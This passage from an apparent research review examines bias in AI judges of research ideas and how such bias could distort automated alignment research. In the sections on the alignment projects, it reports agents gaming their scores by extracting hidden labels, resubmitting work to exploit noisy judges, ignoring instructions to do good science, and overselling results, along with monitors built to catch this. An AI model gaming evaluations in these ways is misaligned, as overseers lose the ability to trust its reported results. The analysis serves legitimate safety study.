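The unbiased judge's winner is better than the biased judge's by 0.54 with 10 ideas, and this gap grows to 0.89 with 100 ideas and 1.15 with 1,000. With $b=1$, a larger pool still improves the biased judge's winner, but only half as much as it improves the unbiased judge's. Once $b$ exceeds 2 (in general, $-1/\rho$ when $\rho$ is negative), a larger pool makes the biased judge's winner worse.

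These results depend on $\rho$. If surprise and quality were unrelated ($\rho = 0$), $b=1$ would lower the winner's quality only from 1.77 to 1.45, because surprise would act like extra noise. If $\rho$ were +0.5, rewarding surprise would raise the winner's quality to 1.88. A negative $\rho$ makes sense if quality means being true, since surprising claims are less often true. If quality means impact, Shi and Evans's finding suggests that $\rho$ could be positive.

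When $\rho$ is negative and the judge is noisy, the best weight is also negative. In this example it is about −0.67, which gives a quality of 1.90. Because the judge measures quality imperfectly and surprise suggests lower quality, the judge does slightly better by marking surprising ideas down.

When the winning idea shapes the next pool, the judge's selection effect repeats each round. Suppose each new pool is centered halfway between the old pool's average and its winner, with the same spread as before. After five rounds with $b=1$, the average idea has gained 2.2 in quality and 2.2 in surprise. With an unbiased judge, quality would have risen by 4.4 and surprise would have fallen by 2.2. Training a generator on a judge's verdicts, as with Scientific Thinker, is another form of this feedback.

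### What happened when people carried out AI ideas

Research ideas that reviewers rate highly can turn out worse when carried out, and two studies by Si and colleagues measured by how much. In *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (Si, Yang and Hashimoto, 2024), more than 100 researchers in language processing wrote ideas and reviewed human and AI ideas without knowing which were which. They rated the AI ideas as more novel than the human ones, by a statistically significant margin, and as slightly less feasible.

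According to *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), the AI system wrote 4,000 seed ideas per topic, removed duplicates and ranked the rest in a tournament. So the result applies to ideas that an AI judge had picked from a large pool, not to typical AI ideas.

For the second study, *The Ideation-Execution Gap* (2025), 43 expert researchers carried out randomly assigned ideas, some human and some AI. Reviewers then rated the finished projects. These are the changes from the ratings of the bare ideas:

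| Measure | AI ideas | Human ideas |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Novelty | −1.05 | −0.01 |
| Excitement | −1.76 | +0.08 |
| Effectiveness | −1.88 | −0.05 |
| Overall | −1.98 | −0.63 |

Between proposal and finished project, scores fell significantly more for the AI ideas than for the human ideas on all four measures. For effectiveness, the AI ideas scored 6.00 as proposals, against 4.83 for the human ideas, and 4.13 as finished projects, against 4.78, though the final difference was not statistically significant. Ideas were assigned to researchers at random, so it is unlikely that the human ideas went to better researchers. Reviewers apply stricter standards when there are results to examine, but those standards applied to both groups.

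The fall in novelty ratings is odd, because carrying out an idea doesn't change whether anyone had it before. Reviewers may have spotted earlier work once they saw the details, or disappointing results may have lowered all their scores, which would be a halo effect.

People made all of these ratings, so the studies do not directly measure an AI judge's novelty bias. They do show that a high novelty rating for an untested idea can be a poor guide to its worth. The AI tournament may have made this worse. If the ranking model and the human reviewers favoured the same superficial features, picking winners from thousands of ideas would tend to select ones that seem good only until someone tries them. Researchers could test this by also carrying out ideas the model had ranked low.

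*The Ideation Bottleneck* (Li, 2026) analysed 912 economics papers that AI systems had produced from start to finish, along with 41 recent human papers from two leading journals. In a tournament judged by Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, the human papers won 82.9% of their matches against AI papers. Novelty was one of the judge's five criteria, but any novelty in the AI papers was not enough for them to win most of these matches. A paper's position in the tournament correlated more strongly with the quality of its execution (0.398) than with the quality of its idea (0.216).

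Li found a larger gap between human and AI papers in ideas than in execution. Two models trained on publication decisions gave the human ideas an average 47.1% probability of being exceptional, against 16.5% for the AI ideas. The comparison favours the human papers, because they had already been selected by leading journals and the models had learned from where papers were published. Li also instructed the models to count challenging earlier findings towards originality, so any credit they gave for contradiction came at least partly from those instructions.

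### Ideas that crowd together

Li's AI papers also had little variety. About 74% used difference-in-differences, compared with 24% of the human papers. This method compares changes in a group affected by a policy with changes in an unaffected group. The AI pipeline searches for policy changes to study, which steers it towards this method.

A much larger study found crowding in the ideas themselves. In *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas*, Chen, Zhao and Cohan (2026) started with 11,683 papers from three machine-learning conferences and the journal *Nature Communications*, and identified four to eight earlier works that had probably inspired each one. They gave nine models the titles and abstracts of those works and asked for a new idea, with a motivation and a method. Another model then sorted the human and AI ideas by motivation and by method, with seven types of each.

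The AI ideas crowded into a few types. Between 47.1% and 64.2% of each model's ideas were motivated by a need to connect separate lines of work, compared with 12.1% of human ideas. Combining or unifying existing approaches was the main method in 22.5–38.7% of AI ideas and 5.1% of human ones. Chen and colleagues summarise the spread with normalised entropy,

$$H=-\frac{1}{\log_2 7}\sum_{i=1}^{7}p_i\log_2 p_i,$$

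where $p_i$ is the share of ideas in type $i$. It is 1 when ideas are spread evenly over the seven types and 0 when they all fall into one. For motivations, the human ideas scored 0.926 and the models between 0.550 and 0.758.

More reasoning made the crowding worse in the two models tested. When Qwen3-8B reasoned at length before answering, the share of its ideas that proposed connecting separate work rose from 49.7% to 71.1%. When Qwen3-8B and DeepSeek-V4-Flash were given the same earlier papers, their proposals also tended to be closer in meaning to each other than to the human idea.

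The task may exaggerate the pattern, because asking a model for gaps across several supplied papers encourages it to connect them. Chen and colleagues found the same preference with other prompts, but every version began with a small set of related papers. The human ideas had also passed peer review, which may have removed many simple combinations, whereas the AI ideas were unfiltered. *AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration* (2026) argues that AI agents narrow research in a similar way, but it uses a different method, mapping research areas by the references that papers share.

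Chen and colleagues studied how models generate ideas with no judge choosing among them, so a biased judge can't have caused this crowding. But the crowding could make a judge's novelty bias matter more, because judges seem to mistake simple combinations for discoveries, as Sternlicht and colleagues found. If a generator mostly produces combinations and the judge overrates them, the resulting ideas would get good novelty scores but have little variety.

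The crowding fits less well with the worry about contrarianism, because connecting two accepted methods seldom contradicts anyone. Replacing a component of an existing method accounted for 9.1% of human ideas and 0.9% of ideas from the two models that Chen and colleagues analysed in detail. If these generators have a bias, it seems to be towards safe novelty.

Judging ideas one at a time also hides how narrow they are as a group. Claude Sonnet 4.6's ideas were about as specific as the human ones, averaging 2.60 out of 3 against 2.56, but were much narrower as a group. A literature search that compares each new idea with published papers would not reveal that the same system has proposed a hundred similar ideas.

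Similar ideas also give a judge less to choose from. The selection formula assumes that all $n$ ideas are independent. If 100 ideas amount to only 10 independent ones, $m$ falls from 2.51 to 1.54, and the quality of the idea an unbiased judge picks falls from 1.77 to 1.09. This reduces quality more than giving surprise a weight of 0.5 in the full pool does, so a system with an unbiased judge can still lose much of the benefit of generating many ideas.

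## How a biased judge could mislead automated alignment research

In *automated alignment research*, AI agents carry out research on making AI systems safe and well-behaved. Bias in the judges of this research could be harmful, because developers may rely on the results when deciding whether a powerful model is safe to release. Two 2026 projects at the AI company Anthropic avoided most of this risk by choosing problems with a measurable result.

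### Two projects with a number to raise

In April 2026, *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues) gave nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 the problem of training a strong model with only a weaker model as its teacher, which is called weak-to-strong supervision. The weak teacher stands in for humans who may one day have to supervise models smarter than they are.

The task was to predict which of two chatbot replies people had preferred. A small model labelled the training examples, with some mistakes, and a model eight times its size learned from those labels. The score was the "performance gap recovered",

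$$\text{PGR}=\frac{s-w}{c-w},$$

where $w$ is the weak teacher's accuracy, $s$ is the strong model's accuracy after learning from it, and $c$ is what the strong model achieves with correct labels. If the teacher gets 60% right and the ceiling is 80%, a student that gets 75% right scores 0.75.

The agents proposed ideas, ran experiments and shared their findings and code. A server scored their predictions without showing them the answers. Two of the researchers had already spent seven days tuning four earlier methods and reached a score of 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days, at a cost of about $18,000.

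The results transferred only partly. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the best method scored 0.94 on judging maths answers and 0.47 on judging code. The second-best scored 0.75 on maths but made the code results worse. Anthropic also tried a method on Claude Sonnet 4 with its production training system, but the half-point gain was within the noise. Anthropic's summary describes that method as the agents' most effective, but Wen and colleagues identify it as one that had scored 0.78. The top method may therefore still be untested at that scale.

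The agents also gamed the score in ways none of the researchers had predicted. On maths, one agent noticed that the most common answer to each problem was usually right, so it ignored the teacher. On code, agents ran the programs to see whether they worked. Some tried many random seeds and kept the one that scored best. Others extracted hidden labels by changing their prediction for one test example, resubmitting, and checking whether the score rose. Limiting submissions stopped this only when agents were allowed about ten across hundreds of hours of work.

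The August project covered more kinds of bad behaviour. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents devise training methods against ten known failures of small open models, including deception, sycophancy and giving in to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's safety training). Five Claude Opus 4.8 agents worked on each failure for up to 48 hours. Before training a model, an agent had to describe its method in a short paper without results, and a monitor checked the code for shortcuts such as training on test data.

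Each failure had three to five benchmarks (standard tests). If $c_b$ is the share of the gap between the untrained model's score and a perfect score that a method closes on benchmark $b$, the method's overall score is the geometric mean

$$\Big(\prod_{b=1}^{k}c_b\Big)^{1/k}.$$

A method that closes 80% of the gap on two benchmarks and 5% on a third scores 32%, whereas an ordinary average would give 55%. A method must improve on every benchmark to score above zero, so agents can't succeed by improving on only one.

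The winning methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, according to Anthropic. For all ten failures, the top method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen, and the gains held on models up to 4.7 times larger. In another test, Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of the slightly stronger Claude Opus 4.8 and closed 65% of the gap in about 60 hours, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8. The 65% figure is probably too high, because the agent had been optimising against the same audit that produced it.

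Cheating appeared less common than in April, though the monitor may have missed some. It flagged 39 of the 1,601 methods, and in 26 of those cases an agent had resubmitted the same model in the hope of getting a higher score by chance.

### Measured outcomes instead of taste

In both projects, the score depended on how the trained models performed, not on anyone's opinion of the idea. In August, LLM judges graded answers on some benchmarks, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 ran and scored the audits with Petri, a tool that tests a model's behaviour in invented conversations. But these judges were assessing model behaviour, such as whether a model had helped with a harmful request, rather than rating research ideas, so a bias towards novelty would have had little effect.

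The April results suggest that choosing ideas without testing them would have worked badly. Wen and colleagues had expected several of the successful directions to fail. When they had Claude write a large pool of specific ideas in advance, progress was much slower, partly because many ideas that sounded principled didn't work. Anthropic suggests that running many cheap experiments could make up for a lack of "research taste", the sense of which ideas are likely to work.

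This only applies while experiments take little time and compute. Each training run in April took less than two hours, and each method in August got about 30 minutes on one processor. If a test takes weeks, agents can't try everything and someone or something has to choose which ideas to test, so the judge's taste matters more as experiments need more time and compute.

### An essay with no right answer

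In 2026, Arcadia Impact, an AI safety organisation, gave Claude agents a task without a measurable result. They had to collect evidence and write a blog post arguing that AI safety researchers were absorbing their opinions from Claude. An LLM judge scored each version on several criteria, and the agents could see one another's scores on a leaderboard.

After about 150 submissions, the post had barely changed. The agents had worked out that the judge's scores were noisy, so they kept resubmitting the same text, hoping for a new high score. Most of their changes were to wording or sentence order.

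If the scores for one text are normally distributed with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, the best of $n$ submissions of that text has an expected score of $\mu+m(n)\,\sigma$, where $m(n)$ is again the expected maximum of $n$ standard normal draws. With a $\sigma$ of half a point (an invented figure), the best of 150 submissions would be expected to score about 1.3 points above the mean, without any improvement in the text.

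The team stepped in and asked the agents to do good science, but they kept following their original instruction to maximise the score. A second run with a different Claude model had similar results. One agent, restarted with a fresh memory, began collecting new data from an online forum, but went back to maximising the score after it lost first place on the leaderboard.

The agents exploited a weak judge, which is different from a judge with a novelty bias. They gained by resubmitting the same thing, and nobody tested whether the judge preferred new or surprising content. Having to argue for one side whatever they found may also have encouraged them to exploit the judge.

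Agents also resubmit work in the hope of a luckier score when scores are measured, as they did 26 times in the August project. Only one cheating attempt there reached the top three for its failure, and it was a lucky rerun of a method that already worked. Researchers could also test any winning method on other benchmarks and models, but Arcadia had no comparable test for the essay.

Agents can do well without a useful score. In another Arcadia task, they had to plant a hidden behaviour in a model so that it would survive further training. Their methods reached the top of the scoring scale immediately, so the agents built their own harder tests and used them to improve the methods. The team considered this by far its most successful run.

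### Empirical and conceptual research

Much alignment research has no metric to improve. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith distinguishes empirical from conceptual work. Empirical work resembles ordinary science. A researcher who thinks a training method makes models more honest can predict what a new test will show, and other people can run the test. They still have to interpret the result, but their interpretations usually lead to further predictions.

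Conceptual alignment research includes working out how a future system might deceive its developers, proposing safety methods that nobody can test yet, and combining many findings into a case that a system is safe. People can evaluate this work only by thinking and arguing about it, and they don't find out afterwards who was right. Carlsmith thinks humans have a fairly weak record at this kind of evaluation, and cites persistent disagreements in fields such as philosophy and politics.

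Experts also disagree about which existing alignment research is good, so anyone training a judge on expert opinion would have to decide whose opinion to copy. And when a human colleague writes a theoretical paper, readers often have reason to believe the author was trying to get it right. They have less evidence that an AI agent was, so they have to rely more on the text itself.

Carlsmith is still cautiously optimistic. He thinks empirical work might be enough to build AI systems that safely do alignment research as well as top human experts. Agents doing that empirical work could then test ways of evaluating conceptual alignment research. But someone would have to combine the evidence into an overall judgement of risk, which he regards as a partly conceptual task.

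Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) at the UK's AI Security Institute focus on the overall safety assessment in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*. They argue that automated research could produce an assessment that is convincing but badly wrong, even if no AI system is trying to sabotage the research. They don't discuss novelty bias, but a biased judge could cause this kind of error.

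### From a biased score to a wrong conclusion

No study has traced a judge's bias to a wrong safety decision. The harms described here are inferred from how judges behave on other work and how automated alignment research projects are organised.

**A judge could prefer striking theories to dull, correct ones.** Suppose a model trained to be honest in English also becomes honest in French. One agent suggests that the training data accidentally included some French. Another suggests that training changed a representation of truth that the model uses in every language. If the judge prefers the second theory because it is grander, the next experiments will probably build on it, and nobody may test the simpler explanation by removing the French and retraining the model.

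The nearest thing to a test of this is an extra experiment in the August project, which Chen, Wen and Kirchner describe in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. Agents could train a model only if Claude Sonnet 5 rated their proposed method above 60 out of 100 for surprise. On the benchmarks, the surprising methods did as well as the unfiltered ones or better. In the Petri audits, the model trained with the surprising method against power seeking was much safer than the one trained with the unfiltered method. For sycophancy, the model trained with the surprising method did worse than its unfiltered counterpart and only slightly better than the untrained model.

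Requiring surprise helped in one case and hurt in the other, but there was only one filtered run for each failure, so either result could be luck. Benchmark scores still determined the winner among the methods that passed the filter, whereas in conceptual work the judge would have to pick the winner too.

**Replications and null results could be overlooked.** Suppose ten teams of agents test a training method that has no effect, each with a 5% chance of a false positive. The chance that at least one reports success is $1-0.95^{10}$, or about 40%. If one team does, and the judge scores the other nine teams' null results as uninteresting, the people assessing safety may see only the false positive. Wen and colleagues point out that agents' logs record failed attempts by default, so the null results would still be available, but someone would have to look for them.

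Null results have been some of the most useful findings so far. In the August project, one team of agents worked on prompt injection, in which a model obeys instructions hidden in material it is processing. When the team was scored on a single benchmark, its best method closed 70.9% of the gap on that benchmark. On two other prompt-injection benchmarks, the same method closed 2.0% of the gap on one and widened it by 11.9% on the other. A reader who saw only the first result would think the problem was largely solved.

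**Safety claims could become overstated.** In the rewriting experiments, AI reviewers gave higher scores to papers that stated their claims assertively. Agents that learn from such scores would have a reason to write "eliminates deception" where "reduces deception on four tests" is accurate. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* describes AI systems already overselling their work and failing to mention problems. This happens mostly on large or difficult tasks whose results are hard to check automatically, which include much of alignment research.

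People overstate results too, and the August project shows how small changes of wording can hide a problem. Anthropic's summary says the agents found fixes without degrading the models' capabilities. Chen and colleagues report in an appendix that scores on a test of following instructions fell for all ten winning methods, five of them by 9.5 to 12 points. Each drop was within its margin of error, so the methods passed the capability check. But drops in all ten are hard to attribute to chance, even though some of the comparisons share a baseline. The version with the more cautious title says the methods "largely" preserve capability, which is closer to the evidence.

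Anthropic also reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap on deception, while human researchers closed 20%. The agents' figure averages the best results from several runs, one of which included more than 150 attempts. The human figure averages the results of proposals by six researchers, who could not test or revise them. Claude's best method performed only 20% better than the best human idea. Anthropic explains all this, but a judge that rewarded the most impressive comparison would favour the comparison of 85% with 20%.

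**A biased judge could favour dramatic findings of misalignment over ordinary explanations.** The agents that extracted hidden labels in April could be described as plotting against their overseers, or as raising the score they had been told to raise, through a server that accepted unlimited submissions. The behaviour is worrying either way, but the two explanations lead to different predictions. If the agents were just pursuing the score, they should stop extracting labels when doing so no longer raises it. A judge that preferred the more alarming explanation might reward a paper that left out this test.

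False alarms could lead researchers to work on the wrong problem and developers to start ignoring real warnings. The same bias could make one model look too dangerous and another too safe, depending on what the judge found surprising. A judge that favors contrarian findings would overrate evidence of scheming where most people expect a model to be safe, and evidence that a simple method works where most people expect danger.

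**Judges built on the same model could share an error.** Bowkis and colleagues give the example of ten papers that all support a model's safety but rest on one shared assumption. Suppose the model is equally likely to be safe or unsafe at the start, and each paper has an 80% chance of a reassuring result if it is safe and a 40% chance if it isn't. If the ten papers were independent, ten reassuring results would make the model $2^{10}$, or 1,024, times as likely to be safe as unsafe, which leaves about a 0.1% chance that it is unsafe.

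Now suppose there is a 10% chance that the shared assumption is wrong, and that each paper would then have an 80% chance of reassuring people whether or not the model was safe. The ten papers now multiply the odds by

$$\frac{0.8^{10}}{0.9\times0.4^{10}+0.1\times0.8^{10}}\approx 9.9,$$

and the chance that the model is unsafe is about 9%. More papers of the same kind would barely help, because the multiplier can never exceed 10.

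If the same judge selected all ten papers, they may agree because of its taste, just as they might because of a shared assumption. In the August project, Claude Opus 4.8 did the research, checked the code for forbidden shortcuts and reviewed suspected cheating, so any kind of cheating it doesn't recognise could get past all three stages. Hidden benchmarks limited the damage in that project, but there is no such benchmark for testing an argument about a future system.

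### The warning that looks wrong

A judge that prefers conventional work could do the opposite harm by discarding a correct but unfamiliar warning. Much of the evidence on how judges treat unusual work suggests that they have this bias or no preference either way, so this risk deserves at least as much attention as a bias towards dramatic claims.

Alignment research depends on warnings about unfamiliar problems more than most fields do. Chen and colleagues list unknown or rare failures among the main ways their own approach could break down, because agents can't work on a problem that no benchmark measures. Someone has to suspect the problem first, perhaps from a theoretical argument or a few odd transcripts. A judge that scores proposals by how well they fit the existing literature would probably give a low score to one based on that suspicion.

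Some ideas in the field began without experimental support. Carlsmith notes that AI systems are now capable enough for researchers to test some hypotheses about deceptive alignment, in which a model only pretends to share its developers' aims. Earlier discussion was mostly theoretical, and a judge that insisted on experiments would have rejected much of it.

This harm is also harder to notice, because nobody investigates a true warning after the judge rejects it, and the proposal stays in a log with thousands of others. People do read the false alarms that a judge promotes, so they may find the mistake.

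### Could experiments correct the bad choices?

In empirical work, tests could often catch a biased judge's mistakes. The April project's production test showed that one promising method gave no clear gain on a larger model, and the August project's extra benchmarks exposed a problem with the prompt-injection fix. A judge may send agents after an exciting but false theory, but if the theory makes predictions that someone can easily check, the mistake wastes little more than some computing time.

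Experiments do less to correct a judge's bias when the judge also chooses which ones to run, because theories it is biased against go untested. Passing a test can also be misleading. In April, methods that exploited accidental patterns in the maths and code data still did well on test data chosen to differ from the training data.

Some questions also can't be tested safely, such as whether a dangerous system would seize power if given the opportunity. *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities* argues that alignment may lack tasks with safe feedback, while developers who want a more capable model can test what it can do. Bowkis and colleagues make a similar point using the example of physicists who believed for decades in the ether, a supposed medium for light waves, until later experiments corrected them. An overconfident safety assessment could lead to the release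 of a dangerous model before anyone had found the error.

### Could people catch them?

In both Anthropic projects, people chose the problem and the scoring method, and they examined how the agents got their results. Wen and colleagues say that understanding and checking the agents' solutions took far less time than inventing them would have. Human review is a safeguard as long as there are few finalists and people can understand their methods.

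But one person would need about 13 working weeks to read the 1,601 short papers from the August project, at 20 minutes each. If a judge picks the 20 papers that people read, its bias affects which papers they see. The readers may also share that bias, because human reviewers have mixed attitudes to novelty.

Training can make this worse. Bowkis and colleagues point out that agents trained on human approval learn to avoid the mistakes people notice, so the mistakes that remain tend to be ones people miss. AI systems may also make errors that reviewers wouldn't think to look for. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of an agent that names a file "scheming_test.py", which could reveal to the model under test that it is being tested.

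Arcadia's runs show how a summary can mislead even an attentive researcher. In one run, a researcher thought all the agents had stayed focused. When the team paused individual agents and questioned them, it found that one had used more than ten submissions on near-duplicates to exploit noise. In the second run of the essay task, the researcher had dismissed the whole effort, but questioning the agents revealed periods of real research. The agents' descriptions of their work also became harder to understand as the runs went on.

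### Could several judges cancel one another's errors?

Averaging works well against random noise. If each score in the essay example were the average of nine readings with independent random errors, the standard deviation would fall from 0.5 to about 0.17 points, and the expected gain from 150 resubmissions would fall from 1.3 to about 0.4 points. The readings could all come from the same model.

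It works less well against errors that judges share. If $k$ judges have errors with the same variance $\sigma^2$ and a correlation of $r$ between any two, the variance of their average is

$$\sigma^2\,\frac{1+(k-1)r}{k}.$$

Averaging the scores of five judges reduces the error variance by 80% compared with using one judge if their errors are unrelated, but by only 32% if the errors have a correlation of 0.6. If all five judges overrate surprising theories by half a point, the average score for those theories will also be half a point too high, and adding more judges with the same bias won't change that.

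Using models from different companies should lower the correlation, but probably not to zero, because the models are trained on much of the same literature. In the study by Bao and colleagues, for instance, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash both rated AI-written hypotheses as more novel than the scientists' own. Chen and colleagues measured the novelty of the agents' methods by averaging six ratings per idea, all from Claude models. Averaging reduces the noise in the ratings, but it doesn't show whether Claude models as a group rate novelty differently from other judges.

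Disagreement between judges may be more useful than their average. If four judges dismiss a warning and one takes it seriously, averaging their scores will hide the warning, but a rule that sends split decisions to a person would get it reviewed. That rule fails when every judge dismisses the warning for the same reason.

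## What reduces the bias: instructions, rubrics, calibration and neutral wording

Besides adding extra judges and human readers, developers can change the AI judge's instructions, the question it answers, how they interpret its scores, or the text it receives. Researchers have tested versions of most of these changes, mainly to reduce leniency, bad novelty grades and sensitivity to wording. None of the tests below used surprising conclusions, so they provide little evidence about contrarianism bias.

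### Stricter instructions

The easiest change is a stricter prompt. Ho and colleagues told their 12 models to call a proposal low-soundness unless the idea and experiments were clearly strong and well justified. The average false-positive rate fell from 74.0% to 19.9%, but the approval rate for high-soundness proposals also fell, from 91.8% to 36.2%.

We can model a judge as giving each proposal a private score and approving everything above a cutoff. A stricter prompt raises the cutoff, so the judge approves fewer proposals, both good and bad. A better judge would score good and bad proposals further apart, and $d'$ measures that separation. Here are five of the models under both prompts, with $d'$ calculated from the published rates.

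| Model | Approved, low-soundness | Approved, high-soundness | $d'$ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 71.8% → 27.8% | 97.2% → 66.4% | 1.33 → 1.01 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 80.3% → 23.6% | 98.1% → 60.4% | 1.22 → 0.98 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 62.8% → 5.6% | 94.8% → 18.8% | 1.30 → 0.70 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 98.0% → 60.7% | 99.4% → 76.1% | 0.46 → 0.44 |
| GPT-5.4 | 35.4% → 0% | 74.6% → 0% | 1.04 → undefined |

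GPT-5.4, the least lenient model under the ordinary prompt, rejected everything under the strict one, and its smaller version approved almost nothing. Among the other ten models, $d'$, which measures how well a model separates good proposals from bad ones, fell in eight, stayed the same in one and rose slightly in one. The measure assumes that scores for good and bad proposals are equally spread out. If they aren't, changing the approval threshold can change $d'$ by itself. So the drop may not mean that the strict prompt made the judging worse, but there is no sign that the prompt improved it.

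Moving the approval threshold can still be worthwhile if it was in the wrong place. Opus 4.6 had been far too lenient, and its macro-F1 rose from 60.2 to 69.1. The right threshold also depends on how much of the incoming work is bad. Of the 327 proposals that experts judged, they called about 74% unsound. On this set, the strict prompt raised the average share of correct verdicts from about 50% to 71%, but led to approval of only a third of the sound proposals. That tradeoff might suit a developer whose generator produces mostly bad ideas, but probably not a funder looking for rare good ones.

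Approval is also slightly more informative under the strict prompt. Using the average rates, and again taking soundness as a proxy for truth, approval raises a claim's chance of being true from 10% to 12% under the ordinary prompt and from 10% to 17% under the strict one.

Strict prompts do even less to reduce the effect of wording. In one such prompt, Li and colleagues told AI reviewers to require concrete evidence for high ratings and not to reward presentation unless it changed the scientific assessment. The average rating of the rewritten papers fell from 6.30 to 4.93, but the papers stayed in much the same order, with a rank correlation of 0.86 between the two prompts.

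The score gap between assertive and cautious novelty claims averaged 0.47 points under the standard prompt and 0.61 under the strict one. For evidence framing, it rose from 0.46 to 0.72. Because results varied across reviewers, Li and colleagues conclude only that strictness has no consistent effect on sensitivity to rhetoric. Still, directly instructing the reviewers to ignore presentation was not enough to shrink the average gap.

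Some judges score good and bad papers so similarly that no cutoff would separate them. In *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026), human reviewers gave clear rejections an average of 3.4, borderline papers 5.4 and clear accepts 6.8. Two language models, given the same papers without figures, gave every group an average between 7.0 and 7.2. A cutoff of 6.5 would pass nearly everything, and one of 7.1 would divide the papers almost at random. Similarly, *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?* (2026) finds that when language models wrote entire conference reviews, their scores barely rose with the quality of the paper.

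### Narrower questions

A developer can ask the judge a more specific question instead of telling it to be more severe. Sinhahajari and colleagues did this after their experts complained that model-written research questions were narrow. Their rubric scores "source-boundedness" from 0 to 3, where a high score means the question stays too close to one background paper, dataset, metric or ablation (a test that removes one component of a method).

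The 50 cases that experts had judged were used to check how often an AI judge and an expert picked the same winner. The experts always chose the less obvious question. The AI judges chose first by which question was less obvious and then by which was less tied to its source.

| Judge and expert | Judge asked about non-obviousness | Judge asked about narrowness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, expert 1 | 22% | 72% |
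| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, expert 1 | 28% | 76% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, expert 2 | 40% | 46% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, expert 2 | 34% | 50% |

Most of the large increase in agreement with expert 1 comes from a shared lean towards the authors' questions, which the experts chose in 78% and 56% of cases. A judge that always picked the authors' question would have matched both experts better than either model did. The narrowness rubric corrected the overall direction of the verdicts, but there is little evidence that it helped identify the particular cases where an expert preferred the model's question.

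The two judges were more consistent with each other when asked a concrete question about narrowness than when asked a vague one about non-obviousness. On narrowness, they picked the same winner in 86% of cases, compared with about 75% expected by chance given their general leanings. On non-obviousness, they agreed in 52% of cases, compared with 47% expected by chance. The concrete question therefore seems to measure something real, while the vague one seems to measure hardly anything that the two models share.

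But the experts cared about more than narrowness. A revised prompt lowered the average source-boundedness of Gemini's questions from 1.00 to 0.47, the same as for the authors' questions, and the experts still preferred the authors' questions. The experts also agreed with the narrowness scores less often in that round (42–50%). A generator trained against this rubric could learn to write broad questions that aren't good.

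### Calibrating the grades

Calibration changes how people interpret a judge's scores without changing the judge. In its simplest form, a developer subtracts the average amount by which a model's scores exceed human scores. The correction has to be fitted to each model and venue. *LLM-as-a-Reviewer* reports that Llama 3.3 70B rated papers 1.50 points higher than humans did on ICLR 2023 and 2.43 higher on NeurIPS 2022, while GPT-5.4 rated them 0.54 lower on ICLR 2025. Subtracting a constant can't remove novelty bias, because it shifts the scores of novel and ordinary papers by the same amount.

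The novelty grades that crowd into 3 and 4 need something more elaborate. Schopf and colleagues call their method Think-Probe-Respond, after its three steps.

1. **Think.** The model receives an idea, the related papers and descriptions of the five grades in words, without numbers. It reasons about the idea but doesn't yet give a verdict.
2. **Probe.** The program stops the model at the last word-piece of its reasoning and copies its hidden state, the long list of numbers that the final layer has computed at that point. A small classifier turns these numbers into a grade.
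3. **Respond.** The program inserts the description of that grade into the model's text, and the model continues from there with a written justification.

The classifier is a logistic regression. If $h$ is the hidden state, the probability of grade $k$ is

$$P(k\mid h)=\frac{e^{w_k\cdot h+b_k}}{\sum_{j=1}^{5}e^{w_j\cdot h+b_j}},$$

where training on ideas with known grades sets the weights $w_k$ and constants $b_k$. The language model itself doesn't change, and an ordinary processor can do the training.

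Across nine open models, the method beat the best competing approach for each model by an average of 22.3% in relative terms, like going from 18 to 22. It also spread the grades out. The largest Gemma 3 model scored 18.2 on grade 1 and 25.4 on grade 5, while most directly prompted models scored zero on both. The Qwen3 models still never correctly identified a grade-1 idea.

The final macro-F1 scores, between 20.0 and 25.2, are still not far above chance. The test set has only 15 grade-1 ideas, so recognising one or two more can noticeably change a model's score. The reasoning also seems to add less than the method's name suggests, since probing at its first word-piece gave an average of 20.0, compared with 22.3 at the last.

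Think-Probe-Respond needs access to a model's internals, which the developers of closed models don't provide. Zyskind instead asked several current models for written novelty ratings and averaged them. He then used ideas with known grades to learn a rule that converts the average into a final grade. For example, if ideas that reviewers graded 5 usually averaged above 3.7 (an invented figure), the rule can turn a 3.8 into a 5. This method scored 24.3, which is within the range of Think-Probe-Respond's scores, while asking GPT-5 directly for grades scored 17.2.

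A rule that only moves the cutoffs stretches the scale without changing the order of the ideas. It helps when a judge ranks ideas reasonably well but doesn't use the ends of the scale, but it would only magnify noise in scores as close together as the 7.0–7.2 above. Both methods learn to imitate human reviewers, so they would reproduce any novelty bias the reviewers had.

Some of the gain from either method could also come from models recognising the papers behind the ideas, which they do more often when the ideas are highly graded. Zyskind's check suggested that four of the models used for Think-Probe-Respond recognised between 3% and 29% of the ideas. Testing both methods on new ideas with new grades would show how much of the gain would remain without this recognition.

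### Rebuilding the answer from separate checks

Zyskind's other correction addresses the opposite of novelty bias, the tendency to make open questions sound partly answered. In one session, the model judges whether anyone has studied the question. In separate sessions, it checks how much of the question each cited paper covers, usually by reading the full text. A fixed template, rather than the model, then produces the final answer, so the model can't blur the judgment. The answer includes the judgment, what the closest paper leaves unanswered, and a list of the other papers as related work.

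This raised the share of open questions that GPT-6 Astra plainly reported as open from 8% to 95%. When all six models received the same papers, the share rose from 52% to 92%.

Simply telling a model to state its judgment first achieved much less. The opening sentence matched the separate judgment 91% of the time, but plain reporting rose only from 52% to 63%, because later paragraphs still credited earlier papers with most of the work.

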